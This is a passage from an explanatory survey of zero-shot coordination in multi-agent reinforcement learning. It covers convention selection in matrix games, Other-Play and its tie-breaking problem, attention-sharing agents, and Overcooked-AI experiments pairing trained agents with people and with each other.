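Against a random partner, A and C each average (10 + k)/3 points and B averages 2/3, so A and C look worse than B whenever k is below −8. At k = −100, A and C average −30. Claus and Boutilier found that the agents were then almost certain to settle on B, for 2 points a round. The agents reached one of the best outcomes more often as the penalty approached zero.

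How often agents fall into these traps depends on how they learn. Sullivan and colleagues gave pairs of learners 7,500 rounds to practice. Two plain reinforcement learners found the best outcome of the climbing game in 46% of runs, and one of the two best outcomes of the penalty game, with k at −10, in over 99.9%. In Claus and Boutilier's much shorter runs with the same penalty, ordinary learners sometimes ended on a payoff of 10 and sometimes on a payoff of 2.

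Learners do better if a partner's early mistakes have less effect on what they learn. One method that Sullivan and colleagues tested gives each action a bonus based on the highest reward it has produced and how often it produced that reward. Another ignores many low rewards early on, while the partner is still experimenting. Pairs using either method found the best outcome of the climbing game in over 99% of runs.

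These methods are less reliable when the two agents learn in different ways. A plain learner paired with one that ignored early low rewards did no better than two plain learners, and the mixed pair found the best outcome in 47% of runs. An agent using the bonus method did help a plain partner find the best outcome in this game, but in a version where every reward was noisy, that pair did worse than two plain learners.

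Optimism also does not help agents choose between two equally good outcomes. In the penalty game, Claus and Boutilier tested agents that valued each action as if the partner would make the best possible reply. Both A and C then looked worth 10, so the agents kept choosing different actions. Agents that also weighed how likely the partner was to make that reply reached a best outcome every time.

Agents that do better in training can still do worse in cross-play. For illustration, suppose k is −10 and every run finds a best outcome, half of them on A and half on C. Agents from different runs earn 10 when they agree and −10 when they don't, for an average of 0. If every run had instead settled on the inferior convention, B, the agents would all earn 2 with each other because they would share the same convention.

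### Common conventions crowd out rare ones

Training runs do not always spread evenly over the available conventions. Sriraman and colleagues built a matrix game with four conventions that give the same reward but contain one, one, two and six actions. Players score if they choose actions from the same convention, even if the actions differ.

Chance favors the largest convention by more than its size suggests. With ten actions, there are 100 possible pairs of choices, and 42 of them score. The six-action convention accounts for 6 × 6 = 36 of the 42, the two-action convention for 4, and the others for 1 each. If two agents start at random and their first match settles the matter, 86% of training runs end up in the largest convention and only 2.4% in each of the smallest. Out of 40 runs, about 34 would land in the largest, and there is a 38% chance that none would land in a given one-action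 convention. (All of these figures are illustrative.)

The agents that Sriraman and colleagues trained showed the same kind of imbalance. Most followed the largest convention, and very few followed the ones that were hardest to find.

A skewed set of agents can inflate cross-play scores. With the illustrative proportions above, two randomly chosen agents share a convention 75% of the time. If a partner is equally likely to follow any of the four conventions, the same agents succeed only 25% of the time.

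The imbalance also affects any agent that trains with these partners. Learning to work with a one-action convention would raise its average training score by at most 2.4% of the maximum, so it has little incentive to learn one. To correct for this, Sriraman and colleagues used the cross-play matrix to group the partners by convention. For each training partner, they picked a convention at random, with equal probability, and then an agent within it.

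The researchers tested the resulting agents with fixed partners spread evenly over the four conventions. Training with equal weight on each convention raised the return by up to 40% over training with the skewed set. The researchers have to specify how many conventions the grouping method should look for. The gain was largest when they gave the right number, but every number they tried did better than no correction.

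The test favors the correction because it uses the same equal weights as the corrected training. If most real partners followed the largest convention, preparing equally for all four would help less and might do harm. Sriraman and colleagues assume equal weights because people's preferences may differ greatly from those of trained agents, which is reasonable when nothing is known about the partners. Reweighting also cannot prepare an agent for a convention that none of the training runs found.

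### Other-Play and the odd lever

Designers can try to train agents that don't adopt arbitrary conventions, instead of preparing agents for every convention. Hu and colleagues explain their method, Other-Play, with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score 1 if they choose the same one. If nothing distinguishes the levers, the strangers can only choose at random, and they score 0.1 on average.

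Suppose one of the ten levers pays 0.9 instead of 1. Two players who each choose at random among the other nine match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. If both pull the 0.9 lever, they earn 0.9 every time, and they can do this without agreeing beforehand because it is the only lever with a different payoff.

Self-play training never leads to this solution, because two agents that train together can always do better by settling on one of the levers that pay 1. Ordinary self-play maximizes J(π¹, π²). Other-Play instead maximizes

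E_φ[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

Here φ is a symmetry, a relabeling of the game that changes nothing that matters, such as swapping two levers that pay the same. E_φ is the equally weighted average over all such relabelings. A player who always pulls lever 3 is therefore training with a partner who is equally likely to pull any of the nine better levers, and earns 0.11 on average. No relabeling moves the 0.9 lever, so a player who pulls it has a partner who pulls it too. A player trained with Other-Play would choose that lever even if it paid only 0.12.

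The method would also choose the safe action in the penalty game when k is −10. Swapping A and C leaves that game unchanged, so a player who chooses A is equally likely to earn 10 or −10, while B always earns 2.

In practice, the designer shows each agent a separately shuffled version of the game in every training episode and otherwise trains as usual. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the card colors, which raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 with almost no loss in self-play. They also had agents predict whether their own cards were playable, which raised the cross-play score to 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it.

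Shuffling the colors removes only conventions that depend on particular colors. One of the Other-Play agents used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling doesn't change that rule, and a partner still has no way to guess it.

### When symmetry leaves a tie

Hu and colleagues argued that Other-Play was the best possible rule for designers who cannot agree on labels. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein and colleagues showed that the argument fails when several different policies score equally well under Other-Play.

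The problem of coordinating separately trained agents has been defined precisely as "label-free coordination". Several designers receive the same game, but each copy has its own arbitrary names for the players, states, actions and observations. The copies are isomorphic, meaning that a one-to-one renaming turns one into another without changing the rewards, the chances of moving between states or what the players observe. All the designers use the same learning algorithm. Each trains a complete team and keeps only one of its members, and these agents then play together. The best algorithm is the one with the highest average score over such games.

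In a two-round matching game with two unlabeled levers, the players can only choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can be sure of matching again if both repeat the lever or both switch to the other one. Renaming the levers never turns "repeat" into "switch", so the two rules score equally under Other-Play, and each training run may settle on either. If one run learns to repeat and another learns to switch, agents from the two runs that match in the first round are certain to miss in the second.

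Treutlein and colleagues suggest, but don't demonstrate, that ties like this might explain why Other-Play agents in Hanabi still scored more than 8 points lower in cross-play than in self-play. Hu and colleagues found that the simplest networks trained with Other-Play worked together almost perfectly and that scores dropped with more complex ones, so network design evidently influences which solution a run finds.

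The designers could fix the problem by agreeing on a tie-breaking function, which ranks the tied policies and picks the same one in every run. Treutlein and colleagues proved that Other-Play with tie-breaking is optimal for label-free coordination, and that no designer gains by using another method if the others use it. But they take this as a sign that the problem is badly posed, because the tie-breaking function is itself an arbitrary convention that the designers have to share in advance, and zero-shot coordination was supposed to work without one. They propose letting designers share general ideas about how to train an agent, but not code, parameters or random seeds. They leave the exact definition for later work.

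### Watching where the partner looks

Sometimes nothing in the game singles out an option, and the players have to settle on one during play. People often do this by noticing what the other person is looking at. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues built a similar mechanism, MATE (Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming), into trained agents.

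Each agent's neural network weights some parts of the image more than others, and a map of these weights shows where the agent is attending. MATE passes this map to the partner at the next step. It also rewards each agent during training for attending to the objects that its partner is about to attend to. Other-Play's shuffling continues throughout, so the agents cannot learn a convention of looking at the red card or the card on the left.

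In one test of MATE, two agents have to pick the same card out of five. They have seven steps to deliberate before making a final, private choice. The table shows the share of games in which they picked the same card, averaged over 48 seeds.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 100% | About 20% (chance) |
| Other-Play | About 20% (chance) | About 20% (chance) |
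| MATE | 87% | 82% |

Every part of MATE was necessary. Agents trained without the shuffling played perfectly in self-play but at chance in cross-play, because they relied on arbitrary conventions. Agents trained without the partner's attention map, or without the reward for attending to the same objects, stayed at chance.

The comparison reflects the value of having a signal more than the quality of the learning. Other-Play agents in this game receive no information about what their partner is doing, so training could not have raised their chance of a match above one in five. If the agents could see which card their partner was pointing at, Kuusisto and Rönnholm's loop-avoidance rule would guarantee a match within three steps.

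MATE also scored highest in cross-play on two more complicated tasks, with 12 seeds each. In the first, two agents on a grid can collect an apple only if both reach it. MATE scored 0.446, compared with 0.229 for ordinary self-play. The second was OvercookedV2, a version of the cooking game in which each cook sees only part of the kitchen. In the single layout tested, only one cook could see the recipe. MATE averaged 132.2 points, Other-Play 116.8 and ordinary self-play 104.2. Ordinary training with a strong push toward random behavior averaged 125.3, with a margin of error that included MATE's score.

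The Other-Play result in that kitchen shows that the method depends heavily on listing the right symmetries. Earlier researchers had reported only 47 points for Other-Play there, and Benintendi and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to showing each agent a view centered on itself. With the earlier fixed map, the agents had also formed conventions about positions in the kitchen, which shuffling the ingredients did not prevent.

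MATE needs software that recognizes the relevant objects during training, and partners who share their attention maps. A person has no such map to send, and the researchers did not test MATE with people.

### Should agents avoid conventions at all?

Sriraman and colleagues argue that Other-Play is unrealistic for working with people because people don't always choose the option that symmetry singles out. They follow conventions that come from their circumstances and past dealings with others. A driver in Britain keeps left because other drivers there do, and the symmetry between left and right doesn't help another driver who has to share the road with her. On this view, an agent should learn to work with as many conventions as possible.

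In the lever game, an Other-Play agent always pulls the one lever whose payoff differs from the rest. It earns nothing when paired with an agent trained by ordinary self-play, or with a player who always pulls the first lever because it comes first. Treutlein and colleagues note that the best response to a population of self-play agents is to choose at random among the nine levers that pay 1, which earns only 0.11 on average but still more than Other-Play would.

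Defenders of Other-Play can reply that it was meant only for partners who have also prepared to meet a stranger. Treutlein and colleagues see the aim as finding general principles behind how people coordinate without prior agreement, rather than fitting an agent to records of human play in one game. They add that a good agent for this purpose may well form conventions during play, as wait-or-move players do, but it should not start with a private one.

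Games with human partners provide some evidence for Other-Play. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, averaging 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons on the same deck, lower in three and the same in two. Teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent.

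The experiment was small, and the two agents came from different training set-ups, so the shuffling may not explain the whole difference. The experiment shows that people do better with an agent that has fewer private codes, but it does not contradict Sriraman and colleagues' main point, because it did not include an agent that had learned the codes people use. The nearest comparison that Hu and colleagues mention is an earlier Hanabi program, written by hand to suit human players. It averaged about 15 points with people, close to the Other-Play agent's score, though the players and decks were different.

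Sriraman and colleagues tested their own agents only with programmed and trained partners, so they have no experiment with people to compare with this one. Their objection is strongest where people already share a convention, as they do when driving. When a person and an agent share only the rules of the game, the person at least has less to decipher if the agent has no private codes.

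## The Overcooked-AI kitchen and the first experiment with people

In Overcooked-AI, a person and a trained agent can both make soup and both want the same score, but they may have no shared convention for who should fetch the onions or which way to walk. Carroll and colleagues built the game in 2019 because no existing environment was designed to be easy for agents to learn but hard to coordinate in.

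### Making a soup

The kitchen is a grid, and both cooks can see all of it. At each timestep, each cook chooses one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or "interact" with whatever they are facing. For example, a cook interacts with an onion dispenser to pick up an onion, and with a pot to put the onion in.

A pot starts cooking once it holds three onions, and the soup is ready 20 timesteps later. A player then puts the soup on a plate and carries it to the serving area, which earns both players 20 points. One soup takes at least nine interactions: six to pick up the onions and put them in the pot, one to pick up a plate, one to collect the soup and one to serve it. The rules don't assign these steps to particular players.

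The cooks also get in each other's way. If both try to step into the same square, neither moves, as *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) explains.

An episode usually lasts 400 timesteps. A kitchen with one pot cannot reach 400 points in that time, because the pot would have to cook 20 soups without a break.

The current Overcooked-AI software allows soups with up to three ingredients, according to *Cooperative multi-agent environment based on Overcooked*. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) uses kitchens that stock both onions and tomatoes, where a person who dislikes onions might cook only with tomatoes. The 2019 version has a single recipe, so partners can differ only in how they make it.

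### Five kitchens

Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchen maps, called layouts. The distances given here are illustrative counts from copies of these layouts in a code repository at Bielefeld University.

Cramped Room has one pot and only six floor squares, three across and two deep. The cooks have to avoid blocking each other while keeping the pot in use.

In Asymmetric Advantages, the cooks work in separate rooms, with two pots between them that both can reach. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) points out that each cook could make and serve soup alone. The cook on the right can pick up onions without leaving the square beside a pot, but has to walk three squares to serve. The cook on the left can serve from beside a pot, but has to walk three squares to bring onions to it. They therefore do best if the cook on the right fills the pots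 and the cook on the left serves.

Forced Coordination also separates the cooks, but one room has all the onions and plates, and the other has the pots and the serving area. The cooks can't collide, and neither can score alone. Every soup requires passing three onions and a plate across the three counters between the rooms. If the cook supplying them covers all three counters with onions when the other cook needs a plate, work stalls until someone clears a space.

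Counter Circuit is a loop of 14 squares around a long counter, with the onions on one side and the pots on the other. Carrying an onion around to a pot takes six steps. A cook can instead put the onion on the counter for a partner on the far side, so neither has to walk. This is much faster but works only if the partner is there to pick the onion up.

Coordination Ring is a smaller loop of eight squares around a single counter. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that to play efficiently there, players usually need to use both pots and walk in compatible directions.

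Separately trained agents work together much better in some layouts than in others. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) gives these average scores for ordinary self-play agents, using ten random seeds.

| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 66 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 246 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 126 |

When paired with agents from other runs, the agents kept about three-quarters of their self-play score in Cramped Room but only a seventh in Coordination Ring, although their self-play score in the ring was the highest of the three layouts.

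### Which way around the ring?

The map of Coordination Ring comes from *Grid & Layouts*, the documentation for CoGrid, a software package with its own version of the game. The cooks' starting squares come from the Bielefeld copy.

| Counter | Counter | Counter | Pot | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | Floor | Floor | Floor (start) | Pot |
| Plates | Floor | Counter | Floor | Counter |
| Onions | Floor (start) | Floor | Floor | Counter |
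| Counter | Onions | Serving area | Counter | Counter |

A cook can reach the onions only from the bottom-left floor square and the pots only from the top-right one. The trip between them takes four steps in either direction. The path is one square wide, so two cooks walking in opposite directions block each other when they meet. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) describes two equally successful strategies, in which both players walk clockwise or both walk counterclockwise.

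As an illustration, this can be reduced to the matching game, with 1 for a clear path and 0 for a blocked one.

| | Partner walks clockwise | Partner walks counterclockwise |
|---|---|---|
| **Player walks clockwise** | 1 | 0 |
| **Player walks counterclockwise** | 0 | 1 |

If each training run settled on one direction, like the swerving robots, at least about half of all pairs would walk the same way. The agents that scored 287 in self-play should then average at least about 144 in cross-play. They scored 41, so a single choice of direction cannot explain the whole loss.

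The reduction leaves out that a cook makes several kinds of trip. Carroll and colleagues found that their self-play agents usually expected one direction of travel for each part of the job, so an agent may have several small conventions instead of one. If two agents had to match on three independent two-way choices and scored nothing otherwise, they would average an eighth of their self-play score, or about 36 points. This is close to 41, so several small conventions could explain the low score, but so could agents not knowing what to do when someone blocks their path.

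The reduction also treats a mismatch as final. In the kitchen, the cooks can see each other coming, and either can turn back and lose a few timesteps. They stay stuck only if both keep pushing forward or both keep switching at the same moment, as two copiers do in the matching game.

The two directions are also not exactly equal. A cook who always walks clockwise from the pots reaches the serving area before the onions, so they can serve a soup and pick up the next onion on the same lap. If they always walk counterclockwise, they pass the onions while still carrying the soup and need another lap to come back for one. By this count, each soup takes four laps clockwise and five counterclockwise. The counterclockwise cook can avoid the extra lap by stepping back one square after serving, if their partner isn't in the way.

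Instead of circling, one cook could also stay near the onions and pass ingredients over the middle counter to a partner near the pots. When people play, it is often unclear which convention they are using. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a study in which 25 people played in this kitchen. Of 5,000 situations that one agent encountered while playing with them, only 2,349 fitted a specific convention with a probability above 50%.

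### Building a stand-in for a person

Training an agent with real people would take far too many games, so Carroll and colleagues first built models of human players. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded pairs playing each layout for about 1,200 timesteps. They discarded games that ended early or scored less than roughly what one person could earn alone.

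| Layout | Games kept | Approximate minimum score |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 16 | 220 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 17 | 280 |
| Coordination Ring | 16 | 150 |
| Forced Coordination | 12 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 15 | 180 |

The games were three times as long as a usual episode, so the minimum of 150 points in Coordination Ring corresponds to about 50 in 400 timesteps.

The researchers then used behavior cloning, which trains a neural network to copy people by predicting their next action from a description of each situation in the recorded games. Because they had so few games, they described each situation with 64 hand-picked features, such as the player's position relative to the partner, the nearest onion and the nearest pot that was ready.

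For each layout, the researchers divided the games into two random groups and trained a separate model on each. They used one model as a training partner for agents and the other, called the proxy human, to stand in for a person when they tested the agents. Testing with the training partner would have rewarded an agent for learning that model's quirks.

The researchers trained five versions of each model and chose one of each by hand, preferring a proxy human that scored slightly higher than the training model. They expected a model of a person to play somewhat worse than the person and wanted the test to reflect this.

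The models sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues therefore added a rule that made a model take a random action after three timesteps in the same position. With this rule, most models played about as well with themselves as an average person did in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. They did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so the proxy human is less convincing in those two kitchens. Unlike a real person, it also cannot learn during a game.

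Researchers still use these recordings. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) fits a training model to 70% of them and a held-out model to the other 30%. The held-out model learns from only five games in each layout, or three in Forced Coordination.

### The competing agents

Carroll and colleagues compared agents that had prepared for different partners.

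| Agent | Preparation |
|---|---|
| Self-play agent | Learns by playing with itself |
| Population agent | Learns in a group of three agents that play with one another |
| Joint planner | Computes a near-optimal plan for both cooks |
| Human-aware agent | Learns by playing with the training model |
| Human-aware planner | Plans its own actions around the training model's predicted actions |
| Imitator | The training model itself |
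| Gold-standard agents | Learn or plan with the proxy human itself |

The population agents came from population-based training, in which the researchers repeatedly replaced the worst agent in the group with a copy of the best one and slightly changed the copy's learning settings. They thought training with several partners might make these agents more flexible.

The joint planner takes the first step of its plan, sees what the partner does and computes a new plan from there. It therefore always has a plan, even after a surprising move, but each new plan still assumes that the partner will play its part perfectly.

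The learning agents all used proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers gave them small extra rewards for useful steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, and gradually removed these rewards during training. In most layouts, an agent that trained with a competent human model from the start never learned to play well, because it could collect points while the model did the work. The researchers therefore trained the human-aware agent in self-play first and gradually introduced the human model. They skipped the self-play stage in Forced Coordination, where an idle agent earns nothing.

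### Results with the proxy human

The researchers tested the learning agents in 100 games of 400 timesteps for each of five seeds. The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with themselves, but struggled to match even the imitator when paired with the proxy human. The human-aware agent did better than both with the proxy human and came closer to the gold standard.

As with the clumsy cook, the fair comparison is with the best response to the partner, which the gold-standard agent approximates. Even that agent scored less with the proxy human than two self-play agents scored together. Self-play agents paired with the proxy human scored well below the gold-standard agent, so the proxy human's mistakes explain only part of the drop from the score two self-play agents reached together.

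In one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, an agent paired with the proxy human outscored two agents playing together, so self-play scores aren't always an upper limit. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the proxy human's role was hard for agents to learn through reinforcement learning. If so, the two agents scored lower because they lacked a skill, not because their conventions were mismatched.

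The planners took so much computing time that the researchers could test them in only two layouts, over 100 timesteps, and they multiplied the scores by four. The joint planner scored higher when paired with itself than the learning agents did when paired with themselves, but it fell far below the gold standard when paired with the proxy human. Much of this loss seemed to come from planning for a partner who moves optimally, when human play is much slower. A planner can therefore lose points by mispredicting its partner's speed, even if both cooks plan to take the same route.

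The human-aware planner depended heavily on an accurate forecast of its partner. It worked well when given an exact model of the proxy human. When it used the training model instead, it often got stuck in a loop with the proxy human and earned little or nothing for the rest of the game, even though both models had learned from the same pool of players. For the planning tests, the researchers made each model always choose its most likely action, so neither cook did anything random that might have broken the loop.

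### Sixty people in the kitchen

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five layouts with one type of agent: self-play, population or human-aware. The human-aware agent scored highest in three layouts and about the same as the better of the other two agents in the remaining two.

An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, gave F(2, 224) = 6.49 for agent type. If the three types were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. In pairwise comparisons, the human-aware agent did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01).

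Those figures depend on which games are included. Some participants did nothing, and others mostly watched the agent or got in its way. The researchers suspected that these people were testing where the agent would break, since they knew they were playing with an AI. The researchers removed 41 games: 15 with the population agent, 11 with the self-play agent and 15 with the human-aware agent.

When they repeated the analysis without these exclusions, the overall result fell to F(2, 250) = 4.10. They report a p-value below 0.01, but that F value corresponds to about 0.018. The human-aware agent still did significantly better than the population agent, but its lead over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Excluding people who weren't trying to make soup is reasonable, but an agent in ordinary use would meet some of them.

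The analysis also appears to treat every game as a separate observation, since 224 is far more than the number of participants. Two games by the same person are not fully independent, because a skilled player tends to do well in both. The evidence may therefore be somewhat weaker than the p-values suggest.

One conference reviewer of the paper by Carroll and colleagues observed that the error bars for the agents' scores were clearly separated in only two layouts. Another worried that people might improve with practice, since the layouts seemed to come in a fixed order. A fixed order makes it hard to compare layouts, but it matters less for comparing agents, because all three groups of participants played the layouts in the same order.

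In some cases, people scored significantly more with the human-aware agent than pairs of people did with each other. An agent that only imitated people would have struggled to achieve this. The comparison slightly favors the agent, because the human pairs played longer games and the researchers counted only the first 400 timesteps, so those pairs had no reason to rush out a last soup before the cut-off. The researchers expected this effect to be small.

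The human-aware agent's advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy human. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because people can work out what an agent is doing and adjust to it. Such adjustment mostly helps the self-play and population agents, since their habits require more of it. The agents that played with people also had slightly different training settings from those in the final simulations.

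The researchers also tested how well each agent's policy predicted what people would do next. The self-play and population agents predicted badly, often giving very little probability to the action the person took, while the two human models did much better. This fits the idea that a self-play agent fails partly because it acts as if its partner were a copy of itself.

### What went wrong

Carroll and colleagues watched the games to see where the points were lost. They present their interpretations as speculation.

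In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot, while people used both. A person would start filling the bottom pot, and the agent would stand waiting for that person to deal with the soup in the top one. The human-aware agent used either pot, depending on the situation.

In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents usually expected one direction of travel for each part of the task. People had no such preference, so the agents often collided with them and kept doing so until the person gave way.

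The human-aware agent sometimes led and sometimes followed. When it was carrying a plate to the pots, it took the shorter route even if a person was in the way. When it was carrying onions, it tended to adapt to the route the person chose. The map may explain the difference. The pots are three steps clockwise from the plates and five counterclockwise, but four steps from the onions in either direction, so giving way with onions doesn't lengthen the agent's route.

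Cramped Room produced a smaller version of the same problem. After picking up a soup, the self-play and population agents always went right, then down, and served. They could also have gone down, then right, turned to face the serving area and served, but that takes four actions instead of three. The agents kept trying the shorter route even when a person in the top-right corner was blocking it, so people learned to stay out of that corner.

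These failures look like mismatched conventions, but the agents also lacked some basic skills. Preferring the top pot is a convention, but a cook who could also use the bottom pot would lose little when a partner filled it. The agents lost more because they had no useful response to a situation that never arose in self-play. The blocked corner shows the missing skill even more clearly, since going around the person requires no agreement about who does what.

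### Conventions or unfamiliar situations?

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for the human-aware agent's success. The human model behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so an agent that trains with it encounters a wider range of situations. That experience might make the agent more robust even if the agent learned nothing about how people play.

They thought this unlikely for two reasons. Population-based training should make agents more robust, but the population agents failed in much the same way as the self-play agents. A planner can work out what to do from any situation, familiar or not, but the joint planner still did badly with the proxy human.

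The evidence from the population agents is weak. Each group had only three agents, which used the same network design and learned by playing with one another. They may have settled on shared habits and encountered few unusual situations.

The planner is better evidence, because unfamiliar situations cannot explain its losses. Those losses show that expecting the wrong partner can hurt performance by itself. But the researchers tested the planner in only two kitchens, and much of its loss seemed to come from misjudging the partner's speed. A learning agent may fail for a different reason, so the planner's result does not rule out unfamiliar situations as the cause of the self-play agents' losses.

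A more direct test would be to train an agent with partners that behave erratically but not like people. If it played as well with people as the human-aware agent did, the human data would have mattered mainly as a source of variety. Carroll and colleagues conceded that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance, and later researchers tested this by training self-play agents on a wider range of situations.

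## Whether low scores in Overcooked come from conventions or from unfamiliar states

An agent that has only played with copies of itself has seen few of the situations that can arise in a kitchen. If its copies never leave plates on the counters, it gets no practice with plates lying there. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when people left plates on the counters while playing with the trained agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. Even in Cramped Room, the simplest layout, the agents stood in corners or repeatedly put down and picked up an onion, although they could still have carried out every step of making soup.

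This failure has little to do with conventions, since an agent can fetch an onion without agreeing on anything with its partner. The agent was in an unfamiliar state. A state is a full description of the kitchen at one moment, including where the cooks are, what they are holding, and what is in the pots and on the counters. Gessler and colleagues tried to find out how much of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores comes from unfamiliar states and how much from conflicting conventions.

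### The Button Game and the Cat-Dog game

In their Button Game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice presses one of N buttons, numbered from 0, which lights one of 2N bulbs. Button a lights bulb 2a if the pet is a cat and bulb 2a + 1 if it is a dog. Bob sees only the bulb. Both players receive 10 points if he guesses correctly and lose 10 if he doesn't.

Bob can always guess correctly without agreeing on a code with Alice, because an even-numbered bulb means "cat" and an odd-numbered one means "dog", whichever button Alice pressed.

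Agents trained in self-play can still fail with partners they didn't train with. Suppose one Alice always presses button 3. Her Bob only ever sees bulbs 6 and 7, so he learns to read only those. If he then plays with an Alice who always presses button 5, he sees bulb 10 or 11 for the first time and can only guess. With ten buttons and habits spread evenly over them, a Bob would recognize a new Alice's bulbs one time in ten. In this illustrative calculation, the average score would be 10 in self-play and 1 in cross-play.

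Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents using Q-learning. The agents succeeded in self-play but failed with new partners. They also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, and this Bob scored perfectly with every Alice.

The self-play and cross-play scores look much like those of the "always 3" and "always 7" players in the matching game, but the remedy is different. In the Button Game, one policy for Bob is best with every Alice, and he can learn it by seeing enough bulbs. In the matching game, no single action is best with every partner, so even a player who has practiced with all of them still has to find out which one is playing.

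The players also have a real communication problem in the Cat-Dog game, from Hengyuan Hu and colleagues' *Off-Belief Learning* (2021). Alice can signal to Bob without giving up any reward, for example by turning on a light, but nothing in the game connects the light to either animal. She can also give up some reward to let Bob see the pet. This second kind of communication is called "grounded" because Bob can rely on it without knowing what Alice intends.

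Suppose a correct guess earns 10 points, a wrong guess loses 10, and showing the pet deducts 5. Two agents that train together do best by using the light, which earns them 10. If half of the training runs settle on "on means cat" and half on "on means dog", pairs of agents from different runs average 0. Showing the pet earns a net 5 with any partner who guesses what he sees, but self-play training favors the light. Bob may have seen the light on and off thousands of times and still not know what a new Alice means by it.

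### Tests with one right answer

In some Overcooked situations, as in the Button Game, the right action is the same with almost any partner. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) tests agents in many such situations. The idea for the tests came from unit testing in software engineering, where programmers check that a program gives the right output for particular awkward inputs.

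Each test places an agent in a chosen situation and checks whether it does something obviously sensible within a time limit.

| Type of test | Example | Response that passes |
|---|---|---|
| State robustness | The agent is holding an object it doesn't need | Put the object on a counter |
| State robustness | A finished soup is standing on a counter | Pick it up and serve it |
| Agent robustness | The agent is blocking a partner who insists on serving a soup | Move out of the way |
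| Agent robustness with memory | The partner has stopped moving | Take over the partner's tasks |

The right response depends on the partner in agent-robustness tests, but hardly at all in state-robustness tests. In agent-robustness tests with memory, the agent has to watch the partner for a while before it can tell what to do.

Knott and colleagues ran these tests in four new kitchens. No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. Their hand-written planning program scored 86% on state robustness, 95% on agent robustness and 75% on agent robustness with memory, so the tests weren't unreasonably hard. The trained agents failed in situations where they had no convention to match.

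The behavior-cloned models of people did badly too, scoring 21%, 45% and 29% on the same types of test. An agent trained or tested with such a model therefore has a partner that also often fails in the situations these tests cover.

The researchers then tried to broaden the agents' experience by starting training episodes from situations in recorded games between people. This generally raised the test scores, with exceptions in some kitchens. They also paired the agents with 20 unfamiliar partners, half of them behavior-cloned models and half hand-written planners. With these partners, the broader experience did not raise the average reward of agents trained with behavior-cloned models, and it lowered the average reward of agents trained with planners.

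Better handling of unusual states therefore did not lead to higher scores with new partners. Knott and colleagues suggested that this may be because the agents practiced in the wrong states. Two people playing together may rarely produce the situations that a person and an agent produce.

### Sharing states but not partners

Gessler and colleagues collected their practice states from games between the agents they were going to test. Their method, state augmentation, works as follows:

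1. Start with ten agents.
2. Let every possible pair play some games, and store every tenth state from those games.
3. Train each agent in self-play, but start each episode from a randomly chosen stored state.
4. Discard the stored states and repeat the process, for ten rounds in all.

Each agent trains for as many timesteps as an ordinary self-play agent. It never trains with any of the other nine agents, although it trains in kitchens they helped create.

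Suppose one agent in Counter Circuit passes onions across the counter, while another carries them around it. When the two play together, onions pile up on the counter because nobody collects them. The second agent may later start a training episode in that cluttered kitchen, but with a copy of itself. It can learn to make soup despite the clutter, but it gets no practice working with a partner who keeps passing onions, because its reward always depends on how well it plays with its copy.

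The table compares ten ordinary self-play agents with ten state-augmented ones. The scores are averages over 500 episodes, and small differences are due to rounding.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Gap | Augmented self-play | Augmented cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
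| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

Ordinary agents had almost no gap in the first two layouts, so state augmentation had nothing to fix. In the other three, some pairs of ordinary agents worked together as well as agents from the same run, while others failed almost completely. No pair of state-augmented agents failed completely.

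Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap is largely due to poor state coverage, meaning the agents trained in too few of the relevant states. They argue that Overcooked is therefore unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. The result in Forced Coordination supports them, since only 13% of the original gap remains. But 42% remains in Counter Circuit and 60% in Coordination Ring, so the gap did not close in those layouts.

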